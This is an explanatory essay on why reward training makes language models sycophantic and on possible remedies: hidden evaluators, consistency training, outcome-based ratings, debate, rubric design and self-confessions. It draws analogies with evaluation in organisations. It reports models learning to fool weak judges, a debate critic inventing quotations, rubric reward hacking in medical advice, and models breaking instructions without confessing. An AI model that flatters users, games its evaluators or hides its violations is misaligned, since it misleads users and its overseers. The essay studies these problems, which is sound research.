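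Persuasion replaces quality under narrower conditions. In the simulated shop, the honest answer itself displeased users, and in the mathematics experiment, accuracy fell as the judge became easier to fool. The evidence supports the view that training for approval displaces correct answers in some circumstances, but it gives little reason to think that a model has a fixed supply of effort that flattery uses up.

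Average accuracy can hide an increase in persuasive wrong answers. If nine in ten questions in the example are easy, accuracy rises from 54 to 83 per cent, but the share of answers that are persuasive and wrong also rises, from 9 to 11 per cent. More than half of these wrong answers are then on the hard tenth of questions, where users are probably least able to notice the errors.

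## Whether hiding opinions and changing evaluators helps

Government offices in China have two leaders of equal official rank, one who runs the office and one who represents the Communist Party. Both assign work to junior staff, but only one evaluates each employee, and the employee normally knows which. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when employees don't know which leader evaluates them.

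The researchers worked with two provincial governments that employed 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Most wanted a permanent post, which required a satisfactory evaluation. The researchers picked one of each graduate's two leaders at random as the evaluator. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was, and they did not tell the rest until the evaluation the following June. They never told the leaders. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, at similar rates in both groups, mostly because they or their leaders changed jobs.

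When graduates knew which of their two leaders would evaluate them, that leader rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other leader did. When they didn't know, there was no clear gap. The evaluator was chosen at random, so without any influence the two leaders should have given the same ratings on average. Known evaluators also rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher, but hidden evaluators didn't. Hidden evaluators could have favoured these graduates just as easily, so the favouritism seems to have depended on graduates making use of the connection.

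Hiding the evaluator also improved the graduates' work:

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Rating by colleagues (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the leader who wasn't evaluating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluating leader (1–7) | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +2.3% |
| Monthly pay, nurses | +6.2% |

Colleagues had no say in promotions, so graduates had little reason to try to win their favor. Colleagues' ratings of the graduates rose by about as much as the usual gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Nurses earn bonuses mainly for night shifts, and their extra pay equaled the bonus for nearly six more shifts a month, though this estimate comes from only 193 nurses and is imprecise.

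It is less clear what the graduates stopped doing. de Janvry and colleagues count as influence both working harder on the evaluator's own projects and doing personal favours, such as collecting his children from school. They have good evidence of the extra work but only hints of the favours, such as that graduates who knew who their evaluator was more often called relations with supervisors the hardest part of the job. Yet in their model, an hour on one leader's projects is worth as much to the office as an hour on shared work, so overall performance can improve only if people do fewer favours. Some of the measured gain may just be effort that moved to tasks that colleagues and bonus schemes record.

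### Why uncertainty discourages courting

In the signal-jamming model, a worker with one known evaluator chooses an amount of influence equal to $bk$. If either of two leaders may turn out to be the evaluator, a unit of influence aimed at one of them pays off only half the time, so its return is $bk/2$. Suppose that courting both leaders draws on the same evenings and the same energy, so that the cost depends on the total. The worker then stops when

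$$a_1 + a_2 = \frac{bk}{2}$$

With $b$ and both variances at 1, total influence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the waste from 0.125 to 0.03. The fall in total influence depends on the shared budget. If courting one leader made it no harder to court the other, the worker would court each of them half as much, and the total would stay at 0.5.

A tactic that pleases both leaders keeps its full return of $bk$, whichever of them is the evaluator. In these township offices, doing the job well was the surest way to please both. If both leaders had liked compliments equally, hiding the evaluator would not have reduced the return to compliments.

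An organisation that hides who the evaluator is also gives up the chance to rely on the better supervisor's assessment. De Janvry and colleagues note that hiding the evaluator might not improve performance if one supervisor is known to be better at observing and assessing the work and the organisation can commit to using that supervisor.

### Pooled raters are already hidden evaluators

A policy trained on the choices of many paid raters usually has no information about who will score a given answer. Suppose there are 100 raters. Each has a private quirk, such as a fondness for numbered lists, that is worth 1 unit of reward to that rater alone, and all of them value agreement with the user at 0.5 units. If the reward model learns their average taste, catering to one rater's quirk earns 0.01, while agreeing with the user earns 0.5. If each trait starts out in 20 per cent of answers, training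 at β = 2 leaves the quirk at 20 per cent and raises agreement to 40 per cent.

More raters therefore help only if the new ones have different weaknesses. If half the raters scored agreement 0.5 too high and half scored it 0.5 too low, the average bias would be zero. Drawing one rater or reward model at random for each answer, as the Chinese experiment did with evaluators, makes no difference to a policy that can't tell them apart, because the average reward is the same.

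Averaging many votes from one judge doesn't help with weaknesses the votes share either. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward for each solution was the average of eight votes by the same model, and the policy still learned to fool that model.

When users rate answers to their own prompts, the prompt reveals something about the evaluator. Having somebody else rate the answers would hide the evaluator again, but would lose what only the user knows, such as whether an explanation made sense to them. Pooling ratings from different users also loses information about what each one needs. A beginner may need a long explanation that an expert would find tedious, and a reward model that learns their average preference will favour a compromise unless the prompt shows who is asking.

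### Keeping the user's opinion out

Milgrom and Roberts's firms could limit employees' access to decision makers. A language model's developer would do roughly the reverse and keep the evaluator's opinion from the model. An engineer can't slant a forecast towards a supervisor's view without some hint of what it is. A developer could delete opinions from prompts before the model reads them, or train the model to answer as if it hadn't read them.

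In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a question the same way whether or not the user states an opinion. They took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. One method trained the model to give the same response to this version as it had given to the plain one. A second method trained the model's internal activations to match instead of its words. Nobody has to write correct answers for either method, because the targets come from the current model's own answers or activations on the plain question. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from an older model, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90 to 66 per cent.

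The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that a user suggested. The last column is an estimate of how often the model would do so if the user's opinion had no effect. It assumes four options per question and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones.

| Model | Before | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations | If the opinion had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
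| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

On this estimate, training on matching answers closed between 30 and 45 per cent of the gap. It changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 2 points in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved least. A variant that also pushed the model away from its old response to the opinionated prompt made Gemini worse, at 73 per cent.

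Irpan and colleagues also tried something close to deleting the opinion. While Gemma 2 2B read a prompt containing an opinion, they overwrote its activations with those from the same prompt without the opinion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time, almost exactly the estimated ceiling. This isn't a practical remedy, because real prompts don't come with an opinion-free version, but it suggests that most of the sycophancy in this test comes from reading the opinion and that training removed only part of it.

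A user's opinion can also be evidence, so ignoring it can make a forecast somewhat less accurate, though much less so than conforming to it. In the engineer's case, the honest forecast gives the supervisor's hint some weight and has an average squared error of 0.4. The error is 0.5 if the forecast ignores the hint and 0.8 if it tries to match the supervisor's opinion.

Other context should change the answer much more. A patient might write, "I think I should take half the usual dose, because my kidneys don't work well." The first half is an opinion, but the second half is the most important fact in the prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive. Their sycophancy test used only users who were wrong, and their accuracy test used no opinions at all, so a model that had learned to ignore users who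 were right could have done well on both. A fairer test would include users who correct a real mistake by the model and count how often it accepts the correction.

### Review by a committee

More than half of firms have a calibration committee that reviews supervisors' ratings, according to a survey cited in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020). Senior managers on the committee discuss each employee with the supervisor, draw on what other people know, and change the rating if they think it is wrong.

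The committee also learns about the supervisors. Grabner and colleagues studied 952 supervisors at an international professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. Supervisors who showed signs of inflating their subordinates' ratings received lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more clearly between strong and weak subordinates were more likely to be promoted. The firm therefore gave supervisors a reason to be accurate, though these findings don't show whether their ratings became more accurate as a result.

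A developer who copied this scheme would need to define good judgement carefully. A committee that rewarded firm distinctions would promote a rater who always picks the answer that agrees with the user, because that rater's distinctions are firm and consistent. A committee can also mistake real merit for inflation. The generous supervisors in Frederiksen and colleagues' study tended to lead better teams, so marking down all their ratings would have discarded that information.

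Several reward models can also act as a committee. Suppose two reward models give an answer the same score, and adding a flowery conclusion raises one score by 2 and lowers the other by 0.5. The average rises by 0.75, so training on the average makes flowery conclusions more common. If the developer uses the lower score instead, the flowery answer loses 0.5. But if agreeing with the user raises both scores by 0.5, the lower score also rises by 0.5, so training on it still rewards flattery.

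Using the lower score can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose the response had a correct but unfamiliar answer instead of the flowery conclusion, and one model identified it as correct (+2) while the other didn't (−0.5). The scores would be the same as before, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish a model that was misled from one that is more accurate than the rest.

### Judging after the outcome

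A customer who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may leave the conversation happy, then find out at home that the set doesn't have it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to the timing of the rating. A rater who judges right after a conversation has to predict how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. The researchers propose simulating what happens next before asking for the rating.

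In training, a large language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their requirement. Then 200 real people each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, half with each assistant. A choice was worth 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable.

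| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally well at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. People who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

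The remedy works because the assistant can raise a customer's hopes but can't change what the television does. The simulator can judge the product without reading the assistant's description of it. This judgment corresponds to the extra measure that the worker can't influence in the signal-jamming model. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has no incentive to distort the simulation, even an inaccurate one. But training could still reward advice that benefits from the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly treated a supplement as a cure for colds, simulated customers who bought it would report recovering, and training would make the assistant recommend it more often.

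The benefits carried over only weakly to sycophancy outside the shop. On one benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5 per cent, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0 and the one trained on later ratings 66.7. A shop is also an easy case, because the customer has one requirement and soon learns whether the product meets it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and may never know how the alternative would have turned out.

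Ratings based on outcomes lose information about the quality of the decision. Recommending a treatment that works for nine patients in ten is good advice, but the tenth patient will rate it badly. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would correct this but would require more simulation. Mistakes of omission are harder to correct. In the study with real people, those who had bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have marked down an assistant for talking them out of a suitable television.

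### Letting an opponent answer

The coding assistant in the persuasion view can leave out a test log with a low score, and the rater can't be sure the log exists. If a critic with access to the same logs gains from a low rating, it will attach any log the assistant leaves out. Even a rater who never wonders why a log is missing will then see it.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the critic's honesty. Suppose that 30 per cent of answers are right, that every answer comes with a convincing explanation, and that the rater approves an answer unless the critic rebuts it convincingly. If the critic can rebut 80 per cent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, the rater judges 86 per cent of answers correctly. If the critic can also mislead the rater into rejecting half of the right answers, the figure drops to 71 per cent, barely better than the 70 per cent the rater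 would get by rejecting every answer unread.

Kenton and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained a critic against their mathematics model. Without a length limit, the critic's critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because long critiques impressed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, and debate then closed about 45 per cent of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the answer key.

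The critic did not become a neutral expert, because it earned reward only for votes against the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did. When the judge couldn't reason at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the first model had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, even though the replies included accusations and text in capital letters.

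Facing an opponent seems to change what models learn when they are trained to persuade. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that language-model judges answered reading questions more accurately when they heard models trained to win debates. They found no such relationship for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. But Kenton and colleagues describe similar work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They also report that early experiments with human debaters and human judges did not make the judges significantly more accurate, and that later experiments helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

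Debate about a user's household budget would probably work well, because a critic can point to the calculation that gives 9 per cent instead of 12. It should help less when the rater already knows the right figure and prefers the agreeable answer out of kindness, since that rater already has the evidence. When a user asks whether their poem is any good, there may be no decisive evidence for either side, so the judge has to choose based on how well each side argues. Kenton and colleagues expect sycophantic arguments to be harder to detect in such subjective domains, but haven't yet tested debate in them.

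The 150-word limit also loses information, because some errors take longer to explain. The critic's reward does too. A critic that has checked a solution and found it correct could help the judge by saying so, but gets no reward for it. When Kenton and colleagues instead used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

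## Whether weaker incentives and fixed rules help

An organisation that can't hide its evaluators or find better ones can make their judgements matter less. In their chapter for a volume edited by Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts discuss pay and promotion rules that leave employees nearly indifferent to what managers decide. Japanese firms promote by seniority, offer key decision makers lifetime employment, pay people of the same age similar wages and pay senior executives fairly little. Employees can then take part in decisions with little reason to distort them. Some universities make each school cover its spending from its own revenue, so a school gains less by complaining that another gets more money. One drawback of such rules is that too many valued employees quit to earn more elsewhere.

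In the signal-jamming model, halving the pay for looking good halves influence activities. But if the same pay also rewards real work, workers will do less real work too.

### Training less hard

A developer can weaken incentives by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the base policy, which means lowering β. Suppose the reward is 0.4 higher for answers that agree with a mistaken user and 1 higher for answers that explain clearly, and that 20 per cent of the base policy's answers have each trait. Lowering β from 5 to 1 reduces agreement after training from 65 to 27 per cent, but also reduces clear explanations from 97 to 40 per cent.

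*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar problem with small models trained to give medical advice. A second language model scored their answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Training made the advice less appropriate by doctors' standards. A stronger penalty restored its quality only when the models had stopped learning.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to lowering β, and works best when quality rises before it falls. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge. The model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

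Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require stronger judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where stronger judges rated the answers highest.

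If the reward favours agreement from the start, however, there may be no good time to stop training, because agreement grows from the first update and stopping early only limits the increase.

### Giving less weight to ratings that can be gamed

A developer can also lower the weight on one unreliable signal and leave the others alone. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why an evaluator should give such a signal less weight than it seems to deserve. In the signal-jamming model, everyone exerts the same influence, so the evaluator can subtract it. But when people differ in how well they can game the signal, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, the evaluator can't tell a good worker from someone skilled at gaming it.

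In their main example, the evaluator sees a signal $s$ and uses $ws$ as the estimate of quality. Let $q$ be quality and $g$ be gaming ability, which are unrelated and both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A larger weight $w$ makes gaming more worthwhile, so

$$s = q + w\,g$$

The average squared error of the estimate is then

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first part comes from underusing what the signal reveals about quality, and the second from rewarding gaming.

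| Weight on the signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (expects no gaming) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (fits the data it produces) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (the best weight) | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignores the signal) | 1.00 |

A naive evaluator, who collects data before anyone has a reason to game the signal, chooses a weight of 1 and does no better than one who ignores the signal. If the evaluator keeps collecting new data and refitting, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. Lowering it further to 0.59 wastes some information but reduces gaming enough to make the signal more useful overall.

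At a weight of 0.59, there is so little gaming that the data support a weight of 0.74, so the evaluator is tempted to switch. Switching would reduce the error to 0.26 for people who have already acted, but raise it to 0.37 once others adapt to the new weight.

A reward model fitted to ratings of the base policy's answers resembles the naive evaluator, because those ratings were collected before the policy learned to exploit them. The policy's scope for gaming also varies by task, since it can flatter the author of a poem more easily than someone who wants a sum checked.

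**Can a developer keep to the rule?** A developer that fixes the reward for a round of training can still change it between rounds, as OpenAI did when it added users' thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's reward. But a policy without foresight won't act on expected changes as workers do, so the developer doesn't have to convince it that the rule will last. The developer only has to resist raising the weight on user ratings for the next round.

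This means the developer, unlike the firm, can train with a weight of 0.59 and then use a weight of 0.74 to estimate how good the finished model is, without causing more gaming. The advantage shrinks if the developer uses those estimates to choose among many versions of the model, because that choice would again favour the versions that are best at gaming.

Competition makes restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank is at a disadvantage to its rivals if it underuses credit data. A developer that gives users' approval little weight might similarly lose users who enjoy being agreed with.

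Never revising the reward would also be a mistake, because some revisions correct its flaws. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that gave high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the required content was missing. Its method revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

The case for underweighting a signal also depends on what the evaluator wants. A college may value both general aptitude and the ability to prepare for a test. In the example above, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the evaluator cares about, the evaluator should give the signal more weight than the one that fits the data. Some qualities that win a rater's approval, such as clear writing, are also useful to the user, and a developer who gives approval less weight will get less of them.

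### A penalty for agreeing with a mistake

The correction proposed by Shapira and colleagues targets agreement directly. When the user's claim is false, the developer subtracts λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with it. If agreeing answers otherwise earn a constant extra reward Δ, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$e^{\beta(\Delta-\lambda)}$$

Setting λ equal to Δ makes this factor 1, so agreement stays at the base policy's rate. When rewards vary more freely, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

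$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}\mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}\mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

If training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero.

The right penalty can depend on β. In the earlier example with tactful and grovelling answers, λ has to be 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5, even though the average reward slightly favoured correction without any penalty.

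This policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree with mistaken users no more often than the base policy does. The penalty makes all agreeing answers rarer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which agreeing answers or which corrections training favours. A model that has learned to explain its corrections clearly will still do so. But the penalty only prevents an increase in agreement, so if the base policy already agrees with most mistakes, the trained policy will too unless λ is larger.

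Calculating λ for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also consider one penalty for all false claims. Suppose the base policy agrees 20 per cent of the time, β is 2, and Δ is 0.8 on half the prompts and zero on the rest. A shared penalty of 0.5 keeps average agreement at about 20 per cent, but agreement rises to 31 per cent where Δ is 0.8 and falls to 8 per cent where it is zero.

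To apply the penalty, the developer has to know whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with the user. The table shows what happens if the developer can detect only agreement. In this example, the base policy endorses 20 per cent of mistaken claims and 90 per cent of correct ones, β is 5, and the reward favours agreement by 0.4 whether the claim is mistaken or correct.

| Penalty | Agrees with users who are wrong | Agrees with users who are right |
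|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| 0.4, only when the user is wrong | 20% | 99% |
| 0.4 on all agreement | 20% | 90% |
| 0.8 on all agreement | 3% | 55% |

The largest penalty almost eliminates sycophancy, but the model then fails to agree with nearly half of the users who are right.

A detector can also miss implied agreement, as when an answer bases its savings tips on the user's wrong figure without saying the figure is right. Suppose 10 per cent of the base policy's answers agree openly, another 10 per cent agree only by implication, and the detector catches only open agreement. With Δ and λ at 0.4 and β at 5, open agreement falls to 6 per cent, while implied agreement rises to 45 per cent. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors in this way.

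Two years before this theory, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's internal activations. Their first training set contained only questions of opinion, so the probe learned to treat all agreement as sycophantic. They therefore added questions on which the user could be right, and labelled agreement with a correct user as acceptable.

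They then had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. For each comment, they sampled up to 32 candidates and kept the one with the highest reward, using either the ordinary reward or the reward minus the probe's score as a penalty. Sampling more candidates made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalized one. In a smaller test with a second reward model, sycophancy fell even without the penalty, though it fell faster with the penalty.

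The language model did not change during these tests, so it could not learn to evade the probe. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss of general performance to later research, and Shapira and colleagues haven't measured it for their correction either.

### Replacing judgement with a checklist

Milgrom's argument against allowing discretion over decisions that matter little to the firm could also apply to raters. For example, when two answers are equally accurate and complete but one opens with a compliment, the developer loses little whichever one raters choose. But if raters keep choosing the one with the compliment, the reward model learns to score compliments higher. A rule that records a tie in such cases would remove that reward, but it would also discard raters' views on tone, which can matter to somebody who is upset.

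Automatic checks go further and need no judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a check as a rubric with one criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rubrics extend the idea to questions without a single right answer, usually by having a language model mark each criterion as met or not and adding up the points. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

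A rubric narrows the judge's discretion but doesn't remove it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a judge's biases, including sycophancy and a preference for long answers, enter the reward directly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training exploited a judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected.

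| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or credited a claim that the answer merely implied. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

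Using a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. After training with it, models given the rubric rated the trained policy's answers above the untrained policy's, but the ranking reversed when models evaluated the answers without the rubric. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of this problem to the way developers add up the points. When the researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its share of rubric points on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1 per cent, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. It wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

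When a reward adds up points for separate parts of an answer, easy advice can make up for a missing decision. Suppose a model gives the right advice on whether to seek urgent care 30 per cent of the time and reminds the patient to drink water 50 per cent of the time. If each is worth half the reward, always giving the reminder raises the average reward by 0.25, the same gain as giving the right advice on urgent care 80 per cent of the time. If the model earns credit only when it does both, always giving the reminder adds 0.15, while the better advice still adds 0.25.

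Grouping the criteria this way, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also lists failures that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. A language model, not doctors, applied those criteria, and the trained models were small. The damage also varied by subject. Two judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred the trained model's creative and other writing to the untrained model's.

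Developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same list twice. If the criteria have equal weights and the judge's verdicts on them don't change, the average reward for each criterion stays the same, as it does when a rater is chosen at random. Any benefit would then have to come from how the random variation affects learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

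None of these experiments measured sycophancy. A rubric that gives points for correcting the user's false claim should reduce sycophancy, but only if whoever writes the rubric notices the claim. Removing raters isn't enough either, since OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose during a training stage that used only automatic checks.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

A model could instead answer as before and then report what was wrong with its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

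In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can report its own bad behaviour and still keep the reward that behaviour earned. A firm that paid workers for both misconduct and confessing to it would get more misconduct. Training can avoid this because the reward for confessing applies only to the confession.

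In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22 per cent if it broke them in 20 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent if it broke them in 80 per cent.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak, easily fooled judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The answers became less accurate but seemed more accurate to the judge, while the confessions became more honest. OpenAI suggests that giving a truthful account with evidence is generally easier than inventing a false one that convinces a judge. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as initial evidence.

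Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, so a user who reads only the main answer may still act on flattery. The reported tests covered hacking, scheming, broken instructions and invented facts, but gave no separate result for sycophancy. Almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when the model failed to detect its own mistake. A model that flatters out of habit might also fail to detect its flattery. It might also falsely confess to sycophancy after agreeing with a user who was right, giving the user a needless reason for doubt.

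A developer will want to correct the behaviour that a confession reveals. If the developer lowers the reward for the main answer whenever the model confesses, and lets that penalty affect the confession as well, training will make honest confessions rarer. Keeping the two rewards separate preserves the confessions, but the developer then has to find another way to stop the flattery.
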